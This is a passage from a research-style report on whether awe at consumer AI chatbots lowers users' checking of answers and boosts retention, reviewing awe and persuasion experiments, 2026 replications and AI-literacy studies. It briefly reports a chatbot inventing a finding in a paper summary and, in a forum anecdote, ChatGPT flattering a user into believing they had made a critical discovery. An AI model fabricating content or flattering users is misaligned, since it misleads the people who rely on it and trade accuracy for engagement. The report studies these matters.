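# Awe and Wonder as Engagement Drivers in Consumer AI Business Models

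## Awe, persuasion and how consumer AI earns money

Awe is the emotion people feel when they encounter something vast that does not fit their current understanding. Psychologists have mostly studied it with mountains, tall trees and views of the Earth from space. Consumer AI products, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, may also inspire awe, because they do things that many of their users thought only a person could do. If awe leads people to check an AI system's answers less and return to it more often, then a company that depends on returning users has a commercial reason to encourage that awe. Whether any of this happens is a question for both the psychology of emotion and the economics of subscriptions and advertising.

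A woman using a chatbot for the first time might photograph a letter that her great-grandfather wrote in an old German hand nobody in the family can read. Within seconds she has a clear English translation, and she is astonished. She then asks about the regiment the letter mentions, gets a paragraph with a founding date and a list of battles, and copies it into the family history without checking any of it. The translation may well be right, but the chatbot may have made up the regiment's entire history, and she could not tell from the prose.

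Fluent inventions of this kind do occur. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper and reading in the summary that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth caught the error only because it was Illingworth's own paper. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI tells users to treat ChatGPT as a first draft and to verify quotes and data.

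Awe is only one possible reason the woman skipped that step. She may have reasonably assumed that a system able to read the letter probably knows some military history too, or she may not have known where to look. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that users grew more cautious after meeting deceptive information but came to trust ChatGPT more once they saw advantages in using it. Usefulness alone could produce that trust, so researchers have to measure awe itself before they can attribute any effect to it.

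### Defining awe

Most research on awe starts from *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (Keltner and Haidt, 2003). The two psychologists argue that every clear case of awe involves two appraisals, or rapid judgements about a situation. The first is perceived vastness, and the second is a need for accommodation, meaning that the experience does not fit a person's existing mental structures, so those structures have to change. Five further appraisals give awe its different flavours: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural.

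Keltner (2024), in *An excerpt from Dacher Keltner’s Awe*, writes that vastness can be physical, as when a person stands next to a 350-foot tree, but it can also be vastness in time or of ideas, as when scattered beliefs suddenly form one coherent thesis. A chatbot is a text box on a screen, so if it seems vast to anyone, that must be because of how much it appears to know or be able to do.

Researchers measure awe by asking people to rate statements about what they have just felt. Scientific American's *Can You Quantify Awe?* gives sample items from the Awe Experience Scale for awe's two core features, including "I felt in the presence of something grand" for vastness and "I felt challenged to mentally process what I was experiencing" for accommodation. Other items cover slowed time, a diminished self, connectedness and bodily signs such as a dropped jaw. Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues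 (2026) note in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* that researchers have found vastness much easier to elicit and measure than the need for accommodation. This is a problem for research on AI, where users have nothing physically vast to look at and the case for awe depends heavily on their having to rethink what a machine can do.

*Awe in Childhood* also argues that the need for accommodation may not distinguish awe from curiosity, interest and confusion, since there is evidence that they too involve restructuring what one knows. If so, a study that finds users revising their beliefs about AI would also need evidence of vastness to show that they felt awe.

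Wonder is the curious, questioning state that often follows awe. In an interview on the podcast Beauty at Work, Keltner says that when something astounds people, they begin to ask how it could happen and how to explain it. This fits how people write about the two states, with more words of perception for awe and more tentative and complex language for wonder. The woman with the letter felt awe at the translation. She would have felt wonder if she had gone on to ask how a computer reads handwriting, or whether it had read this handwriting correctly.

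Surprise is easier to confuse with awe. In *Shared and Unique Features of Epistemic Emotions*, Noordewier and Gocłowska (2023) asked people to recall episodes of six emotions and rate what had caused them. Awe went with exceeded expectations, as when a tree was bigger than the person thought a tree could be. Surprise went with both exceeded expectations and disconfirmed ones, where something different happened, such as a sudden computer crash. Curiosity went with having too little information, whereas people recalling awe felt they had enough. Participants had probably made sense of the events by the time they recalled them, so that last result may describe the end of an awe experience better than its first seconds.

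Admiration is a response to skill or achievement and does not require either of awe's core features. Someone may admire a fast, accurate typist whose speed is well within what they know to be possible. Fear is a response to danger, and it can mix with awe because some awe involves threat. Noordewier and Gocłowska estimate that about a fifth of awe experiences are threatening. A translator who watches a chatbot do a day's work in a minute could easily feel both awe and fear.

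### Awe at the mountain and awe at the machine

*Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes "integral" emotions, which arise from the choice at hand, from "incidental" emotions, which carry over from something else. A student who recalls first seeing the Grand Canyon and then judges a proposal about university exams feels incidental awe, because the awe has nothing to do with the proposal. The woman amazed by the chatbot feels integral awe when she decides whether to believe it, since the chatbot is also what she is judging.

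The distinction between integral and incidental emotion matters because people can correct for incidental emotion more easily. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) describe someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving child. Their feeling about the child is integral to the decision to give, and their good mood from the sunshine is incidental. People often mistake such a mood for a reaction to what is in front of them, but its influence tends to shrink or vanish when they are reminded that it came from the weather. Such a reminder doesn't work on integral awe, because the feeling is about the AI system itself. Lerner and colleagues add that integral emotions are hard to detach from their object and can override contrary information. They give the example of a traveller who is afraid of flying and drives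 instead, though driving the same distance is more dangerous.

Integral awe also carries some information. A system that has done something very difficult is, other things equal, more likely to manage the next task. But chatbots' abilities are uneven, so reading a letter successfully is weak evidence that a chatbot knows the history of a regiment. An experiment that uses mountain views to induce awe cannot capture this mixture of emotion and evidence, which limits how far its results apply to AI.

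### How researchers detect careless judgement

Scrutiny is how carefully a person checks the quality of a claim before accepting it. *Influence of Different Positive Emotions on Persuasion Processing* (Griskevicius, Shiota and Neufeld, 2010) summarises two ways psychologists describe people judging a message. In systematic processing people weigh its arguments, while in heuristic processing they rely on shortcuts, such as its length or the speaker's apparent expertise. Chatbot answers are long, orderly and confident, which gives readers many such shortcuts. Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel as if somebody had checked it.

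Researchers can't directly observe how people process an argument, so they infer it from what persuades them. In the classic design, students learn that their university may require them to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. They then read nine arguments in favour, totalling about 1,000 words. Some students get strong arguments, such as that starting salaries rose by more than $6,000 over two years at a university with the exam, against $850 at comparable universities without it. Others get weak arguments, such as that a faculty member's son asked his friends and over 55% of them liked the idea. All the students then rate the proposal.

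A careful reader likes the exam after the strong arguments and not after the weak ones. A reader who relies on a shortcut, roughly "nine arguments, so there must be something in it", ends up about equally persuaded either way. The telling quantity is therefore the gap between the two groups:

scrutiny gap = (average attitude after strong arguments) − (average attitude after weak arguments)

A large gap between how persuasive people find strong and weak arguments suggests systematic processing, and a small gap suggests heuristic processing, relative to people in a neutral mood. In the older experiments that Griskevicius and colleagues review, sad participants found strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones, while happy participants found both about equally persuasive.

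To tell whether an emotion changes how carefully people judge a message, researchers need to test both strong and weak arguments. An emotion that made people suspicious of everything would lower their ratings of both, and one that made them agreeable would raise both, even if they were judging just as carefully. Similarly, awed users who accept more of a chatbot's answers may be doing nothing wrong if most of those answers are correct. A smaller gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones would be evidence of lowered scrutiny.

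Awe seems unlikely to make people careless. Griskevicius and colleagues reasoned that its function is to help people build new mental structures when their surroundings are full of unfamiliar information. They therefore predicted that awe would make people more careful, and their experiments with incidental awe found that it did.

### Flattery, use and revenue

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts warrant, can produce the same misplaced trust as awe. In *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a self-described complete amateur recounts being delighted when ChatGPT praised their questions as rare and unusual. ChatGPT later told them that they had made a critical discovery about the system and should report it to OpenAI, and they did. This is one anonymous account that nobody can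 verify, but it describes flattery rather than awe, since the user felt pleased with themselves and people in awe typically report feeling small. A company could also remove either one alone, because a chatbot's flattery doesn't depend on how impressive it is.

Engagement, retention and churn are commercial terms for what users do next. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or active days. Retention is the share of users who are still using it after a given time. Churn is the share of users or subscribers lost in a period, usually a month. Small differences in churn compound. A service that starts with 1,000 subscribers and loses 5% of those remaining each month has about 540 left after a year, a twelve-month retention of 54%. The measures can also diverge. A subscriber who pays every month but hardly opens the app is retained but barely engaged. Someone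 who cancels the paid plan but keeps using the free version counts as subscriber churn, even though the company still has the user.

Most large consumer AI companies combine several sources of income. Under a flat subscription, the user pays the same fee each month however much they use the product, while every answer adds to the company's computing costs. With advertising, other businesses pay to reach users, so income tends to grow with the number of ads people see or click. A free tier without ads earns nothing directly, but the company funds it in the hope that some users will start paying for higher limits or a stronger model. Under usage-based pricing, customers pay per task or per unit of text. This is more common for programmers and businesses, though some consumer plans sell extra credits to people who reach their limit.

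### Four claims

The idea that awe drives engagement, and that companies profit from it, breaks down into four claims:

1. AI evokes awe.
2. Awe lowers scrutiny.
3. Awe raises retention.
4. Some revenue models reward companies for this more than others.

It is not obvious that AI evokes awe. Keltner and his colleague Yang Bai collected 2,600 stories of awe from 26 countries, and the most common source was other people's courage, kindness and strength. Keltner told Beauty at Work that phones and other purchases fell outside the eight categories that covered at least 90% of the stories. But each person gave only one story, which favours major events such as births and battles over experiences with software, and the stories were collected before chatbots were widely used. In Keltner's diary studies, people reported awe two or three times a week, so the emotion is common enough that chatbots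 could be one of its everyday causes.

Even if AI fills people with awe, they may check its answers more closely, or check less and still leave within a month. Awe seems likely to wear off, because once someone has revised their idea of what a computer can do, the same feat no longer exceeds it and the company needs a new feat. Wonder might do more to bring people back. Noordewier and Gocłowska found that the urge to explore was strongest in curiosity and interest, and a user who returns out of curiosity may be fairly careful.

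The claim about revenue concerns incentives. A company paid for returning users gains from whatever brings them back, so the claim could hold even if awe had no effect on scrutiny. An incentive to exploit awe also doesn't show that a company does so. It may decline to despite good commercial reason, or it may astonish users because its product is impressive, without any thought of retention.

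## Laboratory experiments on awe and careful thinking

Griskevicius and colleagues ran the most direct laboratory test of whether awe makes people careless, and found that awe made students harder to persuade with weak arguments. Other experiments had more mixed results, with some linking awe to closer attention to detail and others to belief in supernatural forces or a readiness to agree with the majority. Replications that appeared in September 2026 cast doubt on several of awe's best-known effects but did not test persuasion.

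### Weak arguments after a panoramic view

In the first experiment, 398 students at a large public university believed they were taking part in several unrelated studies, the first about memory. One group wrote for up to twelve minutes about the first time they saw a panoramic view, such as the Grand Canyon or the skyline of a big city. A neutral group wrote about the last time they did the laundry. Five more groups wrote about looking forward to something good (anticipatory enthusiasm), feeling full after a delicious meal (contentment), receiving care (attachment love), giving care (nurturant love) or hearing something funny (amusement). The instructions did not name any emotion, because people may mean different things by a word such as "contentment".

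To check that the tasks worked, the researchers gave them to 197 other people, who rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Awe averaged 5.21 after the panoramic view and 0.81 after the laundry. Happiness after the view was almost as high, at 5.11. Happy participants in older experiments read carelessly, so one might expect this group to do the same.

The students then read either the strong or the weak arguments for the compulsory exam and rated the proposal on five scales from −4 to +4. Their emotions had no detectable effect on how persuasive they found the strong arguments, but did affect how persuasive they found the weak ones. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05.

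| Emotion | Weak arguments, compared with the neutral group | Strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | Less persuasive (p = .034) | Yes (p < .001) |
| Nurturant love | Less persuasive (p = .032) | Yes (p < .001) |
| Amusement | More persuasive (p = .018) | No clear difference (p = .66) |
| Anticipatory enthusiasm | Marginally more persuasive (p = .055) | No clear difference (p = .29) |
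| Attachment love | Marginally more persuasive (p = .062) | No clear difference (p = .46) |
| Contentment | No clear difference (p = .23) | No clear difference (p = .29) |
| Neutral | | Yes (p = .01) |

Students who remembered the Grand Canyon liked the weak arguments less but not the strong ones, as they should have if the memory had simply made them harder to please. The wider gap between strong and weak arguments in the awe group also fits more careful reading. Converting the published test statistics puts that gap at about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 in the neutral group.

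The evidence is weaker than that doubling suggests. Griskevicius and colleagues tested the gap within each group, but not whether it was larger in the awe group than in the neutral group, which is the comparison that would show greater scrutiny. A rough calculation from their figures, assuming ratings varied equally in every group, gives p ≈ .06 for that comparison.

The reported effect of awe on weak arguments is also small, with an eta-squared of .012, so the contrast between awe and neutral accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. The figure is low partly because it measures the difference between two groups relative to the variation among all 398 students. The two groups themselves differed by roughly half a standard deviation. But the weak-argument groups averaged only 34 students each, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a full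 standard deviation.

### A weak essay by a Harvard professor

The second experiment evoked awe differently and used a different test of persuasion. 337 students read a story of about 500 words and tried to feel what its main character felt. In the awe story, the character visits Paris for the first time and looks out over the city from the top of the Eiffel Tower. In the neutral story, the character does the laundry. Three other stories evoked nurturant love, anticipatory enthusiasm and amusement.

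The students then read an essay proposing that their university grade more harshly, so that the average grade would be a C. Its arguments were deliberately poor, such as the claim that stricter grading would make students feel better about themselves. But the essay named a distinguished Harvard professor of education as its author and was laid out to look like it came from the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Students would therefore have reason to be impressed only if they relied on such shortcuts instead of weighing the arguments.

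Awe again made the students less persuaded than the neutral group (p = .036). Enthusiasm made them more persuaded (p = .042), and amusement had a marginally significant effect in the same direction (p = .086). This experiment is the more relevant of the two to chatbots because students could rely on apparent expertise as a shortcut, and the awed students were less inclined to do so.

However, the researchers left strong arguments out of the second experiment because those arguments had worked equally well in every group in the first. As a result, the second experiment alone cannot distinguish careful reading from a general dislike of the proposal.

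The researchers expected awe to have this effect either by making students less certain, and so more cautious, or by making them think more about the essay. Awed students listed more thoughts, about 7.2 on average against 5.1 in the neutral group, but the number of thoughts did not predict how persuaded a student was. Awed students also rated the situation in their story as slightly less certain, at 5.8 out of 9 against 6.3, but the test of whether certainty explained the effect was not significant (p = .215).

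Those thoughts don't fit well with the idea that awe helped students find flaws. Awed students listed about one more favourable thought than the neutral group and hardly any more unfavourable ones, yet they liked the proposal less. Another explanation, which has little to do with scrutiny, is that awe may have lowered persuasion by reducing students' sense of responsibility. Awed students felt less responsible for the situation in their story, and students who felt less responsible were somewhat less keen on stricter grading. That explanation was not statistically significant either (p = .188), so how awe lowered persuasion remains unknown.

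Both of the main results for awe are only just significant. If the true effect were as large as the one observed, a repeat with the same number of students would reach significance only a little over half the time. Still, two results in the same direction from different methods are stronger evidence than one. They count against the simple claim that awe lowers scrutiny, since awed people would then find weak arguments more persuasive. Amusement and enthusiasm did have that effect in these experiments, so a chatbot that makes its users laugh might reduce their scrutiny more than one that astonishes them.

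Popular accounts have stated the finding more broadly. The Greater Good Science Center's *The Science of Awe* (2018), a white paper for the John Templeton Foundation, lists critical thinking and scepticism among the effects of awe. Two experiments on undergraduates judging campus policies cannot support such a general claim.

### Why a mountain view may not predict awe at AI

The awe in these experiments was incidental, meaning it was unrelated to the proposal being judged. In their review of emotion and persuasion, Petty and Briñol (2015) explain that when people think hard about a proposal, an emotion can serve as an argument for it if the emotion is relevant to its merits. A memory of the Grand Canyon is irrelevant to the merits of an exam, but someone amazed by a chatbot could think carefully, count their amazement as evidence and trust the chatbot too much.

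Chatbot errors also differ from the flaws in the weak arguments for the exam. Anyone who reads slowly will notice that a poll of one young man's friends proves very little, but close reading cannot expose a chatbot's false founding date for a regiment. Awe could therefore make the woman with the letter read more attentively and still leave her with an invented history. None of the experiments measured whether awed people check claims against other sources.

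Students were also wary of the exam before they read any arguments for it, and few would have welcomed lower grades, so they had a motive to find fault. Someone who asks a chatbot a question, by contrast, wants an answer and usually hopes it is right.

The theory behind the experiments links careful judgement to revising one's understanding, which raises another difficulty. Someone impressed by a chatbot may revise their understanding by deciding that it knows far more than they had assumed, whereas the revision prompted by a mountain view has no obvious bearing on who deserves trust.

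### Memory, uncertainty and hidden agents

Research on memory supports the view that awe makes people attend to what is in front of them. People often interpret new events through scripts, their general knowledge of how such events go. Danvers and Shiota studied this in *Going off script* (2017), using a short story about a romantic dinner followed by true-or-false questions. A reader relying on a script might "remember" candles the story never mentioned. Across three studies, awe made people less likely to accept false details that fitted the script, but it improved their memory for unexpected details less consistently.

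This agrees with the persuasion experiments and suggests a way awe could help AI users. Someone who remembers a document accurately, without filling in details they expected, is more likely to notice when a chatbot's summary departs from it. But this would help only with material they had read themselves.

The experiments in *Awe and Accommodation*, a dissertation from the University of California, Santa Barbara, had mixed results. Awe increased people's attention to striking features of an image, but it did not reduce the influence of their expectations on where they looked. In a memory task, awe reduced false recognition, but not specifically for items that fitted people's expectations, which is where the theory predicted the reduction. People who felt more awe were quicker to abandon an inefficient way of solving a problem. The memory studies suggest that awe may make people more attentive,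 but it is less clear that it does so by loosening their existing assumptions.

Other experiments give more reason for concern. The five studies in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection* (Valdesolo and Graham, 2014) tested whether awe makes people see intention behind events. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experiencing Awe Increases Belief in the Supernatural*, some participants watched scenes from the BBC's *Planet Earth* and others watched a news interview. The *Planet Earth* viewers were more inclined to believe that events unfold according to the plan of a god or some other non-human entity.

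Answers to questions about God may reflect how people talk about religion after seeing beautiful scenery, so the researchers also used a task with no religious content. Patheos' *Turning to God for reassurance in the face of wonder* (2014) reports that in this task, participants judged which strings of numbers a person had put together. All the strings were randomly generated, but participants who had just felt awe attributed more of them to a person.

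Valdesolo and Graham attributed both results to uncertainty. In their account, people in awe face something they cannot explain, become less comfortable with not knowing, and settle on an explanation that involves somebody's intention. Griskevicius and colleagues started from a similar uncertainty but predicted it would make people more careful. Both could be right in different circumstances. A person who feels unsure can investigate further or accept the first explanation that ends the discomfort, and a chatbot offers an explanation within seconds.

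In 2007, Shiota and colleagues found that people who are generally prone to awe have less need for "cognitive closure", meaning a definite answer in place of ambiguity. This correlation between personality traits need not conflict with the findings of Valdesolo and Graham, who studied people in the minutes after they watched a video. People who are comfortable with uncertainty may seek out more places and ideas that inspire awe.

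Valdesolo and other colleagues later studied attitudes to science. In their first experiment, according to The Psychologist, 127 university students reported their religious beliefs and then watched a five-minute nature video meant to evoke awe, amusement or no particular emotion. Awe made religious students less likely to see science as a valid way to understand the world. Non-religious students' attitudes did not change in the first two experiments, so the researchers tried a subtler measure. According to Scientific American's *How Awe Shapes Views of Science*, they presented evolution in two versions, one unstructured and random and the other orderly. Awe appeared to move non-religious people towards the orderly version, which is the less credible of the two.

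This preference for a neat account over a more accurate one is closer to credulity than belief in God is. Chatbots tend to write neat accounts. But the participants chose between descriptions of a theory that many of them already knew, and nobody tested whether awe made them accept a false claim that was new to them.

The mechanism is also in doubt. The link between uncertainty and supernatural belief resembles an older theory that people who feel they have lost control look for it in God or fate. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reviews attempts to repeat that work. Van Elk and Lodder threatened people's sense of control in seven experiments and found no increase in magical thinking, belief in conspiracies or detection of agents. In a registered replication, whose plan reviewers had approved in advance, Hoogeveen and colleagues found no increase in belief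 in a controlling God.

### Conformity and charismatic leaders

If awe makes people feel small, it may also make them defer to others. *Awe and social conformity* (2023) gives the most direct experimental evidence for this, from two online studies with 593 people in total. Compared with amusement and a neutral state, awe led people to value respecting social norms more. In the second study, awed people also moved closer to the majority's opinion when making an evaluative judgement.

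This is hard to reconcile with the awed students who were unimpressed by a Harvard professor. Awe may increase deference to groups but not to experts. PsyPost's *Experiencing awe can deepen our psychological connection to social groups* describes other research in which awe made people feel more at one with groups they belonged to. Even awe at jellyfish increased people's sense of unity with their country. Alternatively, awed people may conform on matters of taste but become more critical when given arguments to assess. A chatbot is neither a majority nor a professor, although users may take its answer for what most informed people think.

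Feeling small might also make people more modest about their judgement. In 2018 Stellar and colleagues reported that awe increased humility, measured partly by how people described their strengths and weaknesses. FORRT's *Awe and humility*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the finding, by Bertrand and colleagues in 2024, which failed. People disclosed about the same balance of strengths and weaknesses after awe as in a neutral state.

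Research on charismatic leaders comes closer to integral awe, since followers must judge the claims of the same person who impresses them. Menges, Kilduff and colleagues (2015), in *The awestruck effect*, found that followers hold back expressions of emotion around charismatic leaders, but not around leaders who give each follower individual attention. The effect appeared even when participants only imagined a charismatic boss.

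In TED's *The dark side of charisma*, Menges connects this suppression of emotion to careless judgement. Other studies have found that suppressing emotion uses up mental resources and harms thinking and memory, so awestruck followers may be less able to make critical decisions. This is the clearest proposal for how awe at a person could lower scrutiny, but it combines findings from separate lines of research. Menges and colleagues measured whether followers showed their emotions, not whether they accepted worse arguments.

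More direct evidence may not exist yet. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The power and peril of charismatic leadership* notes that Menges and other colleagues later found a lack of systematic research on awe in leadership and responded with a conceptual framework. In an article published by the University of Cambridge, Menges advised awestruck followers to remember that even the most charismatic person is only human. That advice would be of little use to someone amazed by a chatbot, who already knows it is not human and may be amazed for that reason.

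### The 2026 replications

Graziosi and colleagues originally wanted to know whether seeing intention behind events explained why awe seemed to make people kinder and more satisfied with life. When they could not reproduce the basic effects, they tested those effects more thoroughly. They eventually ran six studies, with between 91 and 625 participants in each.

The first three experiments were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with somewhat different methods. In one, 625 people watched a film of Yosemite National Park, a comic film about animals or an old interview about architecture. In another, 570 people wrote about an experience of awe in nature, a happy event or their morning routine. In the third, 91 students wore virtual-reality headsets. Some floated up from above the building they were sitting in until they could see the whole Earth, others made the same journey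 in reverse, and the rest sat in a plain white virtual living room.

All three methods produced awe. On a scale from 1 to 11, for example, people rated their awe at 7.7 after the Yosemite film and 4.3 after the interview. But awe had almost no effect on the other measures. People who watched the Yosemite film were no more likely to see human intention in number strings than people who watched the interview, and their tolerance of uncertainty was practically the same. The only hint of an effect was slightly higher life satisfaction after the Yosemite film than after the interview, and that difference did not appear when the Yosemite film was compared with the comic film.

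In the first two studies, awe did not change overall scores on a questionnaire about how much of a mind people attribute to various beings and objects, including a baby, a dog, God, a tree and a robot. These results do not support the idea that nature awe makes people see minds everywhere. However, the published averages do not separate the robot from the rest, so an effect on robots alone could have gone unnoticed.

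Graziosi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these studies. Participants answered a long series of questionnaires in the same order, so their awe may have faded before the later ones. The researchers therefore ran three direct replications in 2025, using materials from the original authors and about 2.5 times as many participants as the original experiments.

The first of these repeated an experiment by Valdesolo and Graham online, showing the original videos to 300 people. The *Planet Earth* clip again produced awe. Belief in supernatural control averaged 4.75 after awe, 4.39 after amusement and 3.99 after the neutral interview, but the overall difference was not significant (p = .089). The awe group scored significantly higher than the neutral group (p = .028) but not significantly higher than the amusement group (p = .292), so any effect of the films may have come from watching something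 enjoyable. Belief in God did not differ significantly between the groups. Yaden and colleagues, including Valdesolo, had earlier run a direct replication in person with about 300 people, and they also found that awe did not increase supernatural belief overall.

The next replication was of a 2015 experiment by Piff and colleagues, in which writing about awe led people to make more ethical choices. The 188 participants said how likely they would be to act unethically in everyday situations, such as by keeping the extra money if a café gave them too much change. Awe did not significantly change their answers (p = .142). As in the original, it did make them feel more strongly that they were in the presence of something greater than themselves. But psychologists often count that feeling as part of awe, so this result may show only that the writing task induced awe.

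The last one had 263 people imagine climbing either the Eiffel Tower or an unremarkable tower, repeating a 2012 experiment by Rudd and colleagues. The original had found that awe made people more satisfied with life and more drawn to experiences than to possessions. The replication found neither effect, but the Eiffel Tower group also did not report significantly more awe than the other group (2.8 versus 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7). Because it failed to produce awe, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the original claim.

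Graziosi and colleagues suggest that brief films and writing tasks, which they compare to "micro" doses of a drug, may produce too little awe to change anything else. People who reported more awe did tend to score higher on several of the outcomes. But people who are easily moved by a film of Yosemite may differ from others in many ways, so this correlation doesn't show that awe raised their scores. The researchers also suggest that the original results may have been chance findings from small samples, since the earlier experiments averaged about 107 participants each. The large studies fit the chance explanation better, because most of them clearly increased awe. Online participants may have paid less attention than students in a laboratory, but this is a poor explanation for the missing effect on supernatural belief, because Yaden and colleagues ran their replication in person.

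None of the six studies tested persuasion, so they do not refute the results of Griskevicius and colleagues, but they do make those results less secure. The persuasion experiments date from the same period as the failed findings, also had small groups, and evoked awe in very similar ways. In their pretest, awe averaged 4.8 out of 6 after a story about the Eiffel Tower and 0.9 after the laundry story. A different story about the same tower failed in 2025. The difference may be partly due to design, since the 2025 participants compared one tower with another and rated their awe only at the end of the session.

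No one appears to have published a direct replication of the persuasion experiments. The closest study is *Persuasion Processing*, a 2020 conference poster by Parmley, Zhang and colleagues, which found that people feeling serene were more susceptible to weak arguments than people feeling awe. This is consistent with the earlier results, but the difference could arise because awe makes people more careful or because serenity makes them less careful.

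A replication would also need a well-designed persuasion task. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce a classic finding from the persuasion theory behind the exam experiment. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017), Luttrell, Petty and Xu compared the project's procedure with a revised one, and the revised one produced evidence for the original finding. One failed attempt with awe would therefore be hard to interpret unless the researchers had first shown that their strong and weak arguments worked as intended.

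Such a study would not be especially large. The awe and neutral groups in the first persuasion experiment had 137 students in total, so a repeat with only those two groups, at 2.5 times the original size, would need about 340.

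## Studies of awe at AI

Awe at scenery may have made students harder to persuade, but the scenery was unrelated to what they were judging. Studies of awe at AI itself mostly test whether people who find AI awe-inspiring are more willing to use it. In the largest set of studies they were, and the people who knew least about AI felt the most awe. Those studies did not test whether awe makes people check an AI system's answers less carefully.

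### Who wants to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) compares people's AI literacy, their objective knowledge of how AI works as measured by a test, with their AI receptivity, their willingness to use AI or have it do a task. Most people expect the two to rise together. In one online survey of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would target new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

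The researchers found the opposite result by accident. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni recalls that they had written the literacy test for another project and wanted to check that it predicted something sensible, such as AI use. People with lower scores used AI more. The researchers assumed they had made a mistake and repeated the study several times, but got the same result.

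The published paper contains seven studies. Converting their test statistics into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, makes the results easier to compare. A negative correlation means lower literacy went with greater receptivity.

| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI products | −.60 |
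| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | −.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 people matched to the US population | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1 | −.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −.19 |
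| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on ten tasks | About −.17 for tasks that need human traits, +.11 for other tasks |

The correlation in Study 1 is the largest, but it is the least informative about individuals. The researchers measured literacy with Tortoise Media's index of AI talent in each country, which draws on job titles, programming activity and coursework, but a country's supply of AI specialists is a poor guide to what an ordinary resident knows. They measured receptivity with an Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. In countries with twice the talent score, about six percentage points fewer people agreed with statements such as the claim that AI products make their lives easier. Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy with the United Nations' Human Development Index cut that difference to under four points.

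The undergraduates in Study 2 took a 25-question test and read a page ChatGPT had written about a recent war. They then said how they would use a free chatbot like it for assignments including a report on the outbreak of the First World War and a poem about falling in love in Venice. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it. About 42% failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change whether the result was significant.

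Only Study 3 measured what people had already done, and it relied on self-reports. Participants said how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, including image generators and writing assistants. People with lower AI literacy reported using these tools more. General enthusiasm for technology can't explain this, because they were less ready than others to adopt new technology overall. AI literacy had a correlation of .51 with general knowledge of subjects such as history and biology, but it still predicted AI use after the researchers adjusted for that knowledge.

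Because people who know more about AI may prefer to do things themselves, participants in Studies 4 and 6 were asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI do a task, such as creating a recipe or predicting how funny a joke is. Those with lower AI literacy still leaned more towards AI.

Careless answering could produce part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random scores low on the literacy test and near the middle of a rating scale. If attentive people mostly prefer a human, the random clicker looks unusually keen on AI. Tully and colleagues screened for inattention, and in Study 6 they dropped people who admitted to answering randomly. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole link, though it may still inflate it.

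### From magic to awe

Tully and colleagues propose that low AI literacy leads people to see AI as magical, which inspires awe, which in turn makes them more receptive to using it. Suppose an AI system predicts which jokes people will laugh at. Someone who knows little about AI may think this takes a sense of humour, find it magical that a machine has one, and feel an awe that makes them want to use it. Someone who knows that a system can do this by matching patterns has less reason to be amazed.

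In Study 4, the researchers measured the first step by asking how strongly people agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and "Artificial intelligence seems to conjure answers out of thin air". People with lower literacy agreed more.

Study 5 added awe. Participants thought about the AI that powers products and services, and then rated four statements:

- "I experience feelings of awe"
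- "I feel that I am witness to something grand"
- "I perceive vastness and I feel my jaw drop"
- "I have goosebumps and gasp"

These items cover vastness and bodily signs, but none measures the need for accommodation, which is central to the case for awe at a chatbot. Participants were also thinking about AI in general, whereas the woman who photographed her great-grandfather's letter was reacting to something a chatbot had just done for her. The paper reports how awe varied with literacy but not how much awe people felt on average. It therefore doesn't establish that many people feel awe at AI, only that people with low literacy report more of it than others.

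People with lower literacy found AI more magical and more awe-inspiring in Study 5. But the link between literacy and receptivity, which awe was supposed to explain, was very small. Each extra correct answer on a 17-question test was associated with a 0.04-point drop in receptivity on a seven-point scale (B = −.04, p = .024), so someone with five more correct answers would score 0.2 points lower. Literacy accounted for about half a percent of the variation in receptivity.

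The measure of receptivity was also looser than in most of the other studies. One of its four statements was that AI products would profoundly change the person's daily life in the next three to five years. Somebody who dreads AI could agree with that as readily as somebody eager to use it.

People with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI even though they were more afraid of what it would do to humanity and rated it as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article. So lower fear and higher expectations don't explain their receptivity. When the researchers adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger.

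The same group felt more awe at AI and thought it less capable, possibly because people are most amazed by feats they had not expected a machine to manage. The group's greater fear could also mean that some of its awe came from a sense of threat. However, these are differences between groups, so the people who reported the most awe were not necessarily the ones who reported the most fear.

### What a mediation analysis can show

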